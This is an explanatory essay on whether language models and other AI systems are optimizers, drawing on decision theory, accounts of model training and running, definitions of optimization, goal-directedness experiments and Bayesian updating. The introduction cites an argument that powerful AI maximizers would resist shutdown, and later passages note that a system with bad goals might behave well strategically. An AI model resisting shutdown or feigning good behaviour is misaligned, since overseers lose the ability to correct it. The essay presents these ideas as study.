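# Which parts of AI cognition are poorly described as optimizing anything

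## Goals, beliefs and how a language model works

Researchers and commentators often describe artificial intelligence systems as optimizers, meaning that they choose whichever available action scores best against some goal. The description is easy to accept for a chess program that examines millions of positions and plays the move with the highest score. It is harder to know what it would mean for a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. When a model completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris", for example, it is unclear what, if anything, it is maximizing.

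The same question applies to other things such a system does while producing a response, including updating its beliefs on new evidence, deducing a conclusion from premises, learning a task from a few examples in the prompt, and planning several steps ahead. The answer may differ between these processes.

Much of the interest in this question comes from a well-known argument about AI risk. In *AGI-08 Talk*, the AI researcher Steve Omohundro (2009) argued that almost every sufficiently powerful AI system will end up behaving as a maximizer of expected utility, and that even a chess-playing robot of this kind would resist being switched off, because it can't win games while it is off. How widely the argument applies depends partly on how well "maximizer" describes the systems people actually build.

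### Objectives and expected utility

An objective is a standard that ranks possible outputs or outcomes from worse to better. Winning at chess is an objective, and so is keeping errors small when forecasting tomorrow's temperature. A utility function expresses such a ranking by assigning higher numbers to better outcomes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, contemporary decision theorists typically treat these numbers as a measure of preference, so giving one outcome more utility than another just means that the agent prefers it, whether or not it brings more money or pleasure.

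Numbers earn their keep once outcomes are uncertain. The expected utility of an option is the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

$$EU(A) = \sum_{o} P_A(o)\,U(o)$$

Here $P_A(o)$ is the probability of outcome $o$ if the agent takes option $A$, and $U(o)$ is the utility of that outcome. Suppose one option gives a 0.8 chance of utility 10 and a 0.2 chance of utility 0, while another gives utility 7 for certain. The first option's expected utility is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8, so an agent that maximizes expected utility chooses it over the certain 7.

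The sizes of the utilities matter as well as their order, as an umbrella example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows. The chance of rain is 0.6. Taking the umbrella is worth 5 whatever the weather, while leaving it at home is worth 0 if it rains and 10 if it doesn't. Taking it therefore has an expected utility of 5, and leaving it has 4. If the three values are instead 4, 2 and 8, the order of the outcomes stays the same, but leaving the umbrella is now the better choice, with an expected utility of 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4 against 4. So anyone who calls a system an expected utility maximizer is claiming more than that it prefers some outcomes to others. The claim is also compatible with quite different internal mechanisms, because a system's choices can fit the formula even if it never calculates such a sum.

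### Belief and desire

The formula combines probabilities and utilities, which correspond roughly to what philosophers of mind call beliefs and desires. A belief and a desire can concern the same state of affairs, as when one person believes that it is raining in Paris and another wants it to rain there. Beliefs and desires differ in direction of fit, an idea that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* traces to Elizabeth Anscombe and John Searle, among others. A belief is supposed to match the world, and it is true if it does and false otherwise. A desire is satisfied only if the world comes to match it. If the sky over Paris is clear, the believer is mistaken and ought to revise the belief, but the person who wanted rain has made no mistake.

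*Direction of fit*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, describes a robot that shook people's hands. The robot began each handshake with a prior, an expectation held before any evidence, and a single parameter set how much contact with the person's hand would revise it. At a high setting the prior worked like a belief, changing with the evidence, and the handshake was weak and passive, but at a low setting the same prior worked like a desire, staying fixed while the robot gripped firmly and forcefully.

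Philosophers disagree about how to make the idea precise. On Michael Smith's causal account, as *A State of Besire* (2021) summarizes it, a belief tends to disappear when its holder perceives that it is false, whereas a desire tends to persist when its holder perceives that it is unfulfilled. Others, such as Tenenbaum, prefer a normative account based on the aims proper to reasoning about what is true and reasoning about what to do. The causal version is easier to apply to a machine because an experimenter can supply contrary evidence and watch what changes.

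Philosophers often say, however, that belief "aims at truth", and in that sense even a system that has only beliefs and no goals has a standard to meet. That standard is accuracy, which doesn't require the world to be in any particular state. A weather forecaster who wants accurate forecasts has no stake, as a forecaster, in whether it rains. If someone says only that a system "has an objective", it is unclear whether they mean that it aims to be accurate or that it aims to bring about a particular state of the world.

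### How developers train a language model

A language model is a neural network, a very long series of arithmetic operations that uses billions of numbers called weights. A training program, not a person, adjusts the weights in stages.

In the first stage, pre-training, the program feeds the network large amounts of text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point in the text, the network assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The program then computes the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the actual next token. If "The capital of France is" is followed by "Paris", a network that gave "Paris" a probability of 0.9 has a loss of about 0.11, and one that gave it 0.1 has a loss of about 2.30. The program calculates which direction of change in each weight would lower the loss, changes each weight slightly in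 that direction, and repeats the process with more text. The openly published model in *Olmo 3* (2025) was pre-trained on as many as 5.9 trillion tokens.

Predicting text well takes considerable skill. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) give the example of a text that opens with "What is 347 × 28?" and the beginning of a worked solution. To continue it correctly, a network needs some procedure for long multiplication. But pre-training doesn't produce an assistant. Verma (2026) points out in *What Broke & Why* that a freshly pre-trained model asked for the capital of France may respond with further quiz questions about Germany and Italy, because one quiz question usually follows another in the training text.

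Developers therefore continue with post-training. They commonly begin by fine-tuning the model on demonstrations, using the same method as pre-training but with text that shows good responses to instructions. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own attempts, each attempt is scored, and the program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The score may come from a second network trained to predict human preferences, or from a program that checks the answer. In the standard form given in *Native Reasoning Models* (2026), fine-tuning maximizes the log-probability of the expert's text, and reinforcement learning maximizes the expected reward of the model's own output. Expected reward is a probability-weighted average, like expected utility, but of rewards instead of utilities.

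*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, gives an example of the procedure. To train a model called DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the company's researchers drew 16 attempts at each question and rewarded correct final answers and proper formatting. They then scored each attempt by subtracting the group's average reward from its own and dividing the result by the group's standard deviation. Suppose, leaving formatting aside, that 4 of the 16 attempts get a reward of 1 and the rest get 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct attempt scores about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58, and training adjusts the weights accordingly. During training, first-try accuracy on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The responses also grew much longer and came to include checks and alternative approaches, although the researchers did not reward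 length.

Training a language model is optimization in a plain sense, because a program changes the weights to raise or lower a number, such as a loss or reward. In ordinary use, the weights stay fixed and no loss or reward enters the calculation, so the training objective doesn't settle whether the trained model pursues that objective, a different one, or none. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, compare training to evolution, where simple principles produced intricate mechanisms. Natural selection favours whatever leaves more descendants. It produced hearts, which pump blood without pursuing any goal, and people, whose goals often have little to do with leaving descendants. Anthropic's *Persona selection model*, a summary of the work by Marks and colleagues, leaves open whether post-training gives models goals beyond producing plausible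 text.

### What happens when the model runs

A trained model works by repeating the forward pass, a single run of the network from input to output. Every token in the input starts as a vector, a list of numbers, which goes through a stack of layers that each add something to it. Gemma-3-4B-it, a small open model from Google, has 34 layers and 2,560 numbers per vector (Zahedi, Zhu and Wu, 2026, *MicroLens*). The layers contain two kinds of component. Attention moves information between positions, so the vector at the end of "The capital of France is" can pick up what the network has computed at "France". Multi-layer perceptrons process each position separately. After the final layer, the network turns the last position's vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary.

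Agarwal (2026), in *Relation Before Entity*, copied internal vectors from one prompt into another, one layer at a time, and recorded when the answer changed. A prompt about the capital of France yields "French" when given a vector from a question about the language of France, and "Tokyo" when given one from a question about the capital of Japan. In four small open models, the type of fact began to determine the answer at the final position, where the model produces its output, 10 to 16 layers before the particular country did. Copying the vector at the country's own position switched the answer 90 to 100% of the time even in early layers, so the information about the country was present from the start but reached the final position late.

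Some recall takes two steps. Asked to complete "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Austin", and Lindsey and colleagues found an internal representation of Texas as an intermediate step. When they replaced it with a representation of California, the model answered "Sacramento". They also found a more direct path from Dallas to Austin operating alongside the two-step one, and they caution that their tracing method gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Zahedi and colleagues reproduced the central result in Gemma, where the same swap changed the answer from "Austin" at 92% probability to "Sacramento" at 89%.

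A forward pass ends with those probabilities, and a short piece of code outside the network then picks a token. The code can always take the most probable token, or it can sample, which means drawing one at random according to the probabilities. If a model gives "Austin" 92%, plain sampling will pick something else about 8 times in 100. The code adds the chosen token to the input and runs the next forward pass, so a 500-token reply takes 500 passes. Even always taking the most probable token maximizes probability only one step at a time, and the most probable next word may not begin the most probable sentence.

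Since each token feeds into later passes, a model can use its own text as working memory. Many current models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, as DeepSeek-R1-Zero does in its long responses. The chain lets a model reach an intermediate result in one pass and build on it in another, or try an approach and drop it. How much a model relies on this written reasoning varies with the task. When Zahedi and colleagues looked inside Gemma before it had written any reasoning, the correct answer was already the top-ranked word at some point in the network for 89 to 92% of questions that called only for retrieval, and for 39 to 63% of questions with several steps. For puzzles about putting things in order, the answer appeared only as the model wrote its last steps of reasoning. Explaining how a model solves such a puzzle therefore means examining the whole run of passes and the text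 that links them, whereas a single pass may be enough to explain how it recalls a capital city.

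## What makes a system an optimizer

Researchers use the word "optimizing" in several incompatible ways, so knowing what happens in a forward pass does not settle whether the network is optimizing. In the simplest usage, a system optimizes a quantity to the extent that the quantity ends up much higher than it would if the system were absent or behaved at random. *Bottle caps aren't optimisers* (Filan, 2018) gives two counterexamples to this definition. A cap screwed onto a bottle keeps far more water inside than a loose cap would, but it is just a rigid object that somebody designed for the purpose. Filan's liver greatly increases Filan's bank balance, because Filan needs a working liver to earn money, but it would be odd to call the liver an optimizer of income.

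Filan wanted a definition that someone could apply by reading a program's code, without running it. A developer could then check whether a trained system contains an optimizer before deploying it.

### Internal search

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score high on an objective it represents explicitly. A typical chess program qualifies. It generates moves, follows each one some way into the game, scores the resulting positions and plays the move with the best score. Its objective is explicit because the scoring rule is in the program's code, where a programmer can find it and change it.

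"Risks from Learned Optimization" distinguishes being *optimized* from *optimizing*. A bottle cap is optimized to keep water in, because a designer searched through possible shapes and chose one that works, but the cap itself doesn't search for anything. The paper treats image classifiers the same way, since training shaped them to make few errors but they generally don't perform any optimization when they run. On this definition, behaviour alone can't show whether a system is an optimizer. Two chess programs could play identical moves, one by searching and the other by looking up each position in an impossibly large table, and only the first would be an optimizer.

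Search matters because a system that picks its actions by scoring them should keep pursuing the same objective in situations its training never covered. Hubinger and colleagues treat this only as a reasonable assumption, and they concede in a footnote that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for such consistent behaviour.

### Selection and control

Demski (2019), in *Selection vs Control*, replied that this definition covers selection, which is only half of what people mean by optimization. A selection process can try any option, get a score for it, and then try another, and only the option it finally returns counts. The other half is control. Demski's main example is a heat-seeking missile, which has to turn sensor readings into fin movements. The missile flies one path, each adjustment affects which adjustments remain possible, and it can't go back and try another path.

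The difference shows up when someone tries to measure how much a system has optimized. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed measuring how small a target the process hit within the space of possibilities. If a program picks the best of 1,024 listed designs, the target is 1 in 1,024 of the possibilities. The missile has no such list, so an analyst has to decide which other flights to compare with the actual one, perhaps flights with the fins locked or moving at random, and may also have to infer what the missile was steering toward.

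Many systems do both selection and control. A chess program is a controller during a game, since it can't take back its moves, but it chooses each move by selection. It does this selection in its model of the game, while its success as a controller depends on what happens on the board. A program with a faulty model could therefore be excellent at finding the moves its model rates highest and still lose.

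Demski does not formally define selection and control, and finds exceptions to each criterion that might separate them. The most promising criterion is that only the final result matters in selection, whereas every result along the way matters in control. Evolution seems to be an exception, because natural selection tries variants and keeps the better ones, but each variant is a living organism whose fate is already a real outcome. Demski also considers that selection and control may be two ways of analysing a system rather than two kinds of system. Even so, the word "controller" is useful for a system that steers toward a target by reacting to feedback along a single path, whether or not it searches internally.

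### Systems that return to a target

Some alignment researchers define optimization by how a whole physical system behaves, regardless of the mechanism. In their sense, an optimizing system tends to move toward a small set of target states from anywhere in a larger set of starting states, and keeps doing so if disturbed on the way. In dynamical systems theory, the target set is an attractor and the larger set is its basin of attraction.

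One example is a program that calculates the square root of 2 by minimizing $(x^2-2)^2$, repeatedly moving its estimate a small step downhill. Starting from 1, with a step size of 0.05, the estimate goes to 1.2, then 1.33, then 1.39, and approaches 1.414. If someone overwrites the estimate with 1.8 partway through, the next step brings it to 1.35, and it still ends up at 1.414. Most programs would give a wrong answer or crash after a change like that. But this program can't recover from every change. If someone overwrites the estimate with 4, the next step takes it to −7.2, and later estimates grow in magnitude without limit.

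A growing tree also counts. It can lose a branch and still grow toward its full size, though no single part of it does the optimizing. A ball rolling to the bottom of a valley counts only weakly, because a small wall will stop it. With a robot that lifts the ball over walls, the system can withstand many more disturbances, so this kind of optimization comes in degrees. Billiard balls don't count, because nudging one changes where they all come to rest. The bottle cap doesn't count either, because water that has escaped shows no tendency to go back into the bottle.

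Critics have pointed out that the definition is both too broad and too narrow. A metal bar heated at one end meets it, because the bar tends toward an even temperature from almost any starting point, but few people would call the bar an optimizer. The definition also excludes a program that finds the minimum of a function by solving an equation in one step, since there is no running estimate to disturb. Yet that program returns the same answer as the one that went downhill step by step.

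### Direct and amortized optimization

Machine-learning researchers draw a further distinction, about when the work takes place. Direct optimization works out the best answer afresh for each case. Amortized optimization does the work in advance, during training, and leaves behind a mapping that gives good answers without comparing candidates. If $x$ is a case, $y$ a possible answer and $U$ the score, then direct optimization computes

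$$y^*(x) = \arg\max_y U(x,y)$$

where "arg max" means the option with the highest value. Amortized optimization instead looks for good settings $\phi$ of a network $f_\phi$, averaged over many cases:

$$\phi^* = \arg\max_\phi \mathbb{E}_x\big[U(x, f_\phi(x))\big]$$

Once training has found $\phi^*$, the answer to a new case is simply $f_{\phi^*}(x)$.

Suppose a developer has a program that scores replies and wants a chatbot to give high-scoring ones. The chatbot could write 16 replies to every question and send only the best, which is direct optimization and takes about 16 times as much computation per question. The developer could instead use reinforcement learning, as DeepSeek did with its 16 attempts per question, so that the many attempts happen during training and the finished model needs to write only one reply. With direct optimization, writing 1,000 replies instead of 16 will usually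 turn up a better one, whereas the trained model gives the reply it has learned to give, which may be poor in an unfamiliar case.

DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo combined a policy network, which maps a position straight to a move, with a tree search. The network suggested moves and the search examined them. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) point out in *Agents and Devices* that the network plays at a high level even without the search.

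Mixtures like this are common, and some are hard to classify. *Iterative Amortized Inference* (Mittal, Mahajan et al., 2025) explains amortization with the example of predicting how objects move on different planets. The laws of motion are the same everywhere, so a system can learn them once and then estimate only the strength of gravity on each new planet. The paper proposes models that apply a learned update repeatedly, improving the solution a little with each batch of data from the new task. Training fixes the update rule in advance, as in amortized optimization, but the model also improves its answer to the case at hand, as in direct optimization.

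### Where the definitions disagree

Demski discusses a bottle cap, a thermostat, a guided missile, a plant and a chess program, and Hubinger and colleagues discuss bottle caps and plants. The other entries in the table come from applying each definition to the case.

| System | Internal search with a represented objective? | Selection or control? | Tends toward a small target set? | Direct or amortized? |
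|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle cap | No | Neither | No | Neither |
| Thermostat | No: it stores a target temperature but compares no options | Control | Yes, together with the room | Neither, strictly: it follows a designer's rule |
| Guided missile | Probably not: it steers by formula | Control, with a simple model of where the target is | Yes, within its range | Neither, strictly: it follows a designer's formula |
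| Plant | No | Control | Yes | Loosely amortized: evolution did the work in advance |
| Chess program | Yes | Control, with selection for each move | Yes, against opponents it can beat | Direct, often with a learned scoring rule |

Everyone agrees that a chess program is an optimizer and a bottle cap isn't. The dispute is about systems that steer toward something without comparing alternatives. The most awkward of these for Hubinger and colleagues is the guided missile. It tracks its target and corrects its course when the target moves, but if it does this by formula, it isn't an optimizer in their sense. Demski is uneasy about setting such systems aside, because a powerful controller with the wrong target could do serious damage, even though it wouldn't plan to deceive anyone.

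The last column is about a somewhat different question from the others. A learned mapping can produce a chess move, a steering command or the name of a capital city, so we can't tell whether a system steers anything just from knowing that it is amortized.

### Optimality as the analyst's tool

Psychologists and biologists often explain behaviour by showing that it is the best possible behaviour for some purpose. That may sound like a claim that the animal or person is optimizing, but it need not be one. Lewis, Howes and Singh (2014), in *Computational Rationality*, set out a method that makes the difference explicit. The theorist specifies a machine $M$ with limited abilities, a range of environments $E$ and a utility function $U$, and then calculates which of the programs that $M$ can run would do best:

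$$P^* = \arg\max_{P \in \mathcal{P}_M} \; \mathbb{E}_{E}\, \mathbb{E}_{h}\big[U(h)\big]$$

Here $\mathcal{P}_M$ is the set of programs the machine can run, and $h$ is the history of observations and actions that results when the machine runs program $P$ in environment $E$. The prediction is that the person or animal will behave as $P^*$ would.

One example is a laboratory task in which people respond aloud to the pitch of a tone and press a button in response to a picture. They earn points for speed and lose points if they press the button before they speak. Because the timing of each mental step varies, a very short gap between the two responses sometimes puts them in the wrong order, so the best strategy is to leave a slightly longer one. A theorist can calculate the best gap for a mind that selects one response at a time and for a mind that can select several at once, then see which result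 is closer to people's reaction times.

The participants don't have to solve that equation. They adapt over thousands of trials with feedback, and in other cases the adaptation might come from evolution or culture. Lewis and colleagues therefore distinguish the computation needed to find the best program, which the theorist does, from the computation needed to run it, which the mind under study does. They write that the optimization itself is "not ascribed to the agent". Similarly, even if a researcher showed that a language model's probabilities are close to the best anyone could give on the evidence, it wouldn't follow that the model compares sets of probabilities and picks the best.

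These explanations are valuable partly because they can fail. The theorist derives $P^*$ from the machine, the environment and the utility function, without using the behaviour to be explained, so that behaviour may not match $P^*$.

### Any behaviour maximizes something

If the theorist is free to choose the utility function after seeing the behaviour, the description can't fail at all. Shah (2018), in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, gives a recipe that works for any system whatever. Take the system's policy, meaning the complete rule for what it does after every possible history, and define

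$$U(h,a) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the policy takes action } a \text{ after history } h \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Any system maximizes a reward function that gives it 1 for each step on which it acts exactly as it does, and 0 for each step on which it acts differently. Under such a function, a robot that only twitches scores 100 over 100 steps, and a robot that skipped one twitch would score at most 99. Hubinger and colleagues make the same point about a bottle cap, which maximizes a reward for behaving like a bottle cap.

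McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) prove in *Formalising the intentional stance 2* that a policy is the uniquely best one for some combination of goal and environment if and only if it is deterministic, meaning that it never leaves an action to chance. The result covers goals of making some success event happen at least once, in environments that may involve chance. A single policy is usually the best one for many such combinations. Every deterministic machine, however pointless its behaviour, is therefore the uniquely best solution to some problem, and they doubt that asking whether a system is optimal for something can, even in principle, separate agents from non-agents.

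Shah's recipe uses utilities over whole histories, including the system's own actions. One response is to let utility depend only on snapshots of the world, which would give more content to the claim that a system maximizes it. But this restriction also rules out some ordinary preferences, such as wanting to win a game without cheating, since the final position doesn't show whether anyone cheated. Shah sees no reason to assume that an AI system's utility function would be restricted in this way. The recipe shows that we learn nothing about a system from the claim that it maximizes expected utility until someone says more about the utility function. Whether the axioms of expected utility put pressure on advanced systems to have real goals is a separate question.

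### Shorter descriptions

Shah's utility function is the behaviour rewritten in another notation, and it takes just as long to write down. Describing a system by a goal is informative when the goal is much shorter than a list of what the system does. This idea goes back to the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that we are justified in treating something as having beliefs and desires when doing so helps us predict it.

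Orseau and colleagues turned the idea into a calculation that compares two kinds of description. A "device" description gives the system's response to each input, and an "agent" description gives a goal and assumes that the system pursues it fairly well. A falling stone counts as a device, because Newton's laws explain why it follows a parabola and "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't. AlphaGo's policy network is easier to describe as an agent, because a mechanical description is a huge list of weights, whereas "it wants to win at Go" is one short sentence. A thermostat is borderline, because "turn the heating on when it's too cold" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally short.

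They tested the method on a triangle that moves around a small grid containing four coloured balloons. Described as a device, the triangle follows a rule that picks each move based on its last move and what is in front of it. There are 24 such situations with four possible moves in each, which gives about $2.8 \times 10^{14}$ possible rules. Specifying one rule takes 48 yes-or-no choices, while specifying one balloon as the goal takes two. If treating a balloon as the goal predicts the path about as well as the best rule does, the goal is by far the shorter description.

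However, the conclusion depends on how likely the observer thought an agent was to begin with. Suppose a path is ten times as probable if the triangle is an agent as it is if the triangle is a device. Orseau and colleagues start with even odds, so the probability that it is an agent rises to 91%. An observer who started at 1% would get to only about 9%. An agent description also includes, without penalty, a planner that works out how to reach the goal. Orseau and colleagues warn that under some ways of counting this would make everything look like an agent, and they suggest an extra penalty on goals to compensate.

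Filan worries instead that a simplicity test, which easily excludes the bottle cap, could also exclude real optimizers. An optimizer might fall short of its objective in such complicated ways that its code predicts its behavior better than its goal does, and it would be strange if that stopped it from being an optimizer. Poor performance also makes goals ambiguous. Someone who keeps losing at chess may be a bad player trying to win or a good player trying to lose, and simplicity may not decide between them. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) reach the general conclusion that Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents.

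### Predictions in changed conditions

A goal is also informative if it predicts what a system will do in a new situation. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an AI system trained to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. "Go to doors" and "go to red things" fit its training equally well, but they predict different behaviour in a maze with blue doors and some red objects that aren't doors.

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents, roughly, as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently. This standard is hard for a finished device to meet. If an electrician wired a thermostat backwards, so that its "heat" signal turned on the air conditioning, it would go on cooling a cold room indefinitely, whereas a person there would soon try the other setting.

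In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), Arghal, Chen and colleagues gave OpenAI's language model GPT-OSS-20B a text grid of walls and open squares and asked it to move to a goal square one step at a time. Its moves were less often optimal on larger grids and on grids with more walls. But when the researchers rotated, reflected or transposed a grid, or swapped the start and the goal, none of their measures changed significantly. Describing the model as trying to reach the goal square predicted its behaviour well across these changes.

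The model did less well on grids with a key. When a locked door blocked the way, it fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When the door was removed, which made the key useless, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs. Of the moves that weren't optimal, 75% were toward the key. On another set of grids, which had two equally short routes and a useless key on one of them, the model picked up the key 67% of the time. It reached the goal slightly less often on these grids than on matching grids without a key (71% against 76%). A description with one goal gets most of this behaviour right but misses the model's unintended tendency to go for keys.

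It is hard to tell from behaviour whether a system isn't pursuing a goal or is unable to achieve it. Arghal and colleagues note that a system may fail because the task is too hard for it, and that a system with bad goals may behave well when that serves its purposes. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) addresses part of the problem by scoring how well a system's behaviour fits the hypothesis that it is pursuing a given utility function with some, possibly imperfect, level of competence. A policy that minimises the utility can score as high as one that maximises it, because the score depends on whether performance on that utility function is likely to be an accident, and consistent failure isn't an accident either.

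*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) raises a more basic objection, using the example of a mouse that heads for cheese in a maze. If there is no cheese, every path serves the goal of getting cheese equally well, so wandering at random is indistinguishable from pursuing it. If a black hole replaces the cheese and swallows the mouse whichever way it turns, the mouse looks perfect at pursuing black holes, unless the analyst stipulates that an agent must be able to affect its goal. Even with ordinary cheese, the mouse's behaviour fits "get cheese", "get this piece of cheese" and "stop being hungry". An experimenter can separate any two of these goals by changing the maze, as with the red and blue doors, but finer distinctions will always remain untested.

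### Matching mechanisms

The remaining option is to look for the goal inside the system. Shah thinks a utility function that a system stores and uses is likely to produce recognizably goal-directed behaviour, because it has to be simple enough to store. This requirement excludes the enormous list of histories that makes the twitching robot a maximizer.

Arghal and colleagues trained probes, small networks that decode information from a model's internal activity, on GPT-OSS-20B. The probes recovered a rough map of the grid, with the approximate positions of the model and the goal. They also recovered several upcoming moves. The model's moves mostly made sense given this map, even where the map was inaccurate. The model's activity held more information about the layout and later moves before it wrote out its reasoning, and more about the next move afterwards. This is evidence that the model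 represents where it is going, but not yet that it searches, because it could have a map and a plan without having compared that plan with any other.

Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that a system's goals can be found by looking inside it. Different systems, or even different parts of one system, can pursue the same goal by different means, so the goal may have no common internal sign. They trained up to 1,000 small networks on one of two tasks, then trained another network to tell from the weights which task each had learned. It did no better than chance. This test is narrow, since the small networks only sorted data points into classes and had nothing to pursue, and raw weights are much harder to read than the activity that Arghal and colleagues studied. Rajcic and Søgaard's other argument, that a goal can depend partly on a system's surroundings, is harder to dismiss. If a mouse finds cheese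 by looking for something yellow, cheese is its goal partly because the yellow things around it are cheese, and nothing in the mouse's head would reveal that.

They conclude that goal-directedness measures how well an analyst's model fits a system, and is not an objective property of the system. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024), the companion paper to McGregor and colleagues' theorem, likewise treats goals as a perspective that an observer may or may not adopt. This casts doubt on any single test for sorting all systems into optimizers and non-optimizers. It is less of a problem for narrower questions, such as whether a program scores more than one move before it plays.

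### Four questions to ask of any process

Four narrower questions capture most of what the definitions disagree about. Each draws on ideas introduced above, but the combination is this text's own.

1. Does the system compare candidates? This is the search in Hubinger and colleagues' definition and the selection in Demski's.
2. Does it represent the standard inside? A chess program's scoring rule is in its code, while a plant has no apparent target written down anywhere.
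3. Does the output follow when the standard changes? If someone turns a thermostat from 20 to 22 degrees, the room gets warmer. Kenton and colleagues look for a similar kind of responsiveness when they ask whether a system would adapt to a change in what its actions do.
4. Is the standard about the world, or only about getting the answer right? This is the difference in direction of fit between desires and beliefs.

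The answers can differ for the same system. A thermostat doesn't compare possible outputs, but it represents its standard, its output changes when someone turns the dial, and the standard is a state of the room. A simple neural network trained to forecast tomorrow's temperature computes one number from today's measurements without comparing it with any other, and the error that training reduced appears nowhere in the calculation. If its owner decides that forecasts that are too low are now twice as bad as forecasts that are too high, the network will keep giving the same forecasts until someone retrains it. The forecasts also have no effect on tomorrow's temperature, however accurate they are.

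## Inference: updating beliefs and predicting

Belief updating is a good place to start applying the four questions because Bayes' rule specifies exactly what a reasoner should conclude from a piece of evidence. Suppose a forecaster gives rain this afternoon a probability of 0.3 and then sees a dark cloud. Such clouds appear on 80% of days with rain and 20% of days without it, so the forecaster should raise the probability of rain to about 0.63.

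### Two ways to get the same forecast

According to Bayes' rule,

$$P(\text{rain} \mid \text{cloud}) = \frac{P(\text{cloud} \mid \text{rain})\,P(\text{rain})}{P(\text{cloud})}$$

The forecaster multiplies 0.3 by 0.8 to get 0.24, the probability of a dark cloud followed by rain, and 0.7 by 0.2 to get 0.14, the probability of a dark cloud and no rain. The cloud must belong to one of these two cases, so the forecaster divides 0.24 by their sum, 0.38, and gets 0.63. The 0.3 is the prior, and the 0.63 is the posterior, the probability of rain after taking the cloud into account. Philosophers call this way of updating conditionalization.

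The forecaster could also treat the forecast as a choice. A forecast of $q$ has a squared error of $(1-q)^2$ if it rains and $q^2$ if it doesn't. Weighting the two errors by the same two products gives

$$L(q) = 0.24\,(1-q)^2 + 0.14\,q^2$$

A forecast of 0.5 scores 0.0950, 0.6 scores 0.0888 and 0.7 scores 0.0902. The lowest score is at 0.24/0.38, which is again 0.63.

The second calculation adds a reason to prefer 0.63 to 0.7, but doesn't show how anyone arrives at 0.63. The two methods also give different forecasts if squared errors on rainy days start to count double. Someone who picks the forecast with the least expected error will then announce 0.48/0.62, or 0.77, while someone who multiplies and normalizes will still announce 0.63, because Bayes' rule has no term for how much an error counts.

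### Proper scoring rules

The two methods agree on 0.63 only because squared error is a suitable measure. Statisticians call a measure of inaccuracy strictly proper if anyone with probabilities $p$ expects $p$ to be less inaccurate than any alternative $q$. If $I(q,w)$ is the inaccuracy of $q$ when the true state of the world is $w$, this means

$$\sum_w p(w)\,I(p,w) < \sum_w p(w)\,I(q,w) \quad \text{for every } q \neq p$$

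Squared error meets this condition, and its average over a set of propositions is called the Brier score. The logarithmic score, which is the negative logarithm of the probability given to what happened, also meets it. Developers use this loss to pre-train language models, so a model gets the lowest possible average loss by reporting the true probabilities of the next token. Absolute error fails the condition. If a forecaster's probability of rain is 0.63, the expected absolute error of announcing $q$ is $0.63(1-q) + 0.37q$, which is lowest at $q = 1$, so a forecaster minimizing it would announce that rain is certain.

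Yes-or-no beliefs are more sensitive to the choice of standard. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) describes a scheme in which a true belief is worth $R$, a false one is worth $-W$, and suspending judgement is worth 0. Believing something then has a higher expected value than suspending judgement if its probability is above $W/(R+W)$. In our forecaster's case, the probability of rain is 0.63. With $R=2$ and $W=3$ the threshold is 0.6, so the forecaster should believe that it will rain. With $R=1$ and $W=2$ the threshold rises to 0.67, and the forecaster should suspend judgement instead.

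### The accuracy argument for conditionalizing

Epistemic utility theory applies the framework of decision theory to states of belief instead of actions, scoring them on purely epistemic grounds such as accuracy. Its best-known result about updating is Greaves and Wallace's proof, in *Justifying conditionalisation* (2006), that under certain conditions conditionalization is the only updating rule that maximizes expected epistemic utility. The measure of accuracy must be strictly proper, the possible pieces of evidence must form a partition (exactly one of them is true), and the reasoner must be certain that whatever they learn will be true.

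Pettigrew (2012), in *Bayesian epistemology III*, gives a short proof. An updating plan $R$ assigns a set of probabilities $R(E)$ to each piece of evidence $E$ that the reasoner might receive. Because the measure is strictly proper, the posterior $p(\cdot \mid E)$ expects itself to be at least as accurate as $R(E)$. The posterior gives no probability to worlds where $E$ is false, and in the remaining worlds it equals $p(w)/p(E)$. Multiplying through by $p(E)$ therefore turns the comparison into one that uses only the prior probabilities:

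$$\sum_{w \in E} p(w)\,I\big(p(\cdot \mid E),w\big) \le \sum_{w \in E} p(w)\,I\big(R(E),w\big)$$

If $R$ departs from conditionalization anywhere, the inequality is strict for at least one piece of evidence. Adding the inequalities for every piece of evidence counts each world exactly once, so the reasoner expects conditionalization to beat $R$ overall.

In the rain example, the posterior after seeing no dark cloud is 0.06/0.62, or 0.10. Before looking up, the forecaster can calculate that the plan "0.63 if there is a dark cloud, 0.10 if there isn't" has an expected squared error of 0.143. Forecasting 0.3 either way has an expected error of 0.21. Forecasting certain rain if there is a dark cloud and no chance of rain otherwise is only slightly better, at 0.20.

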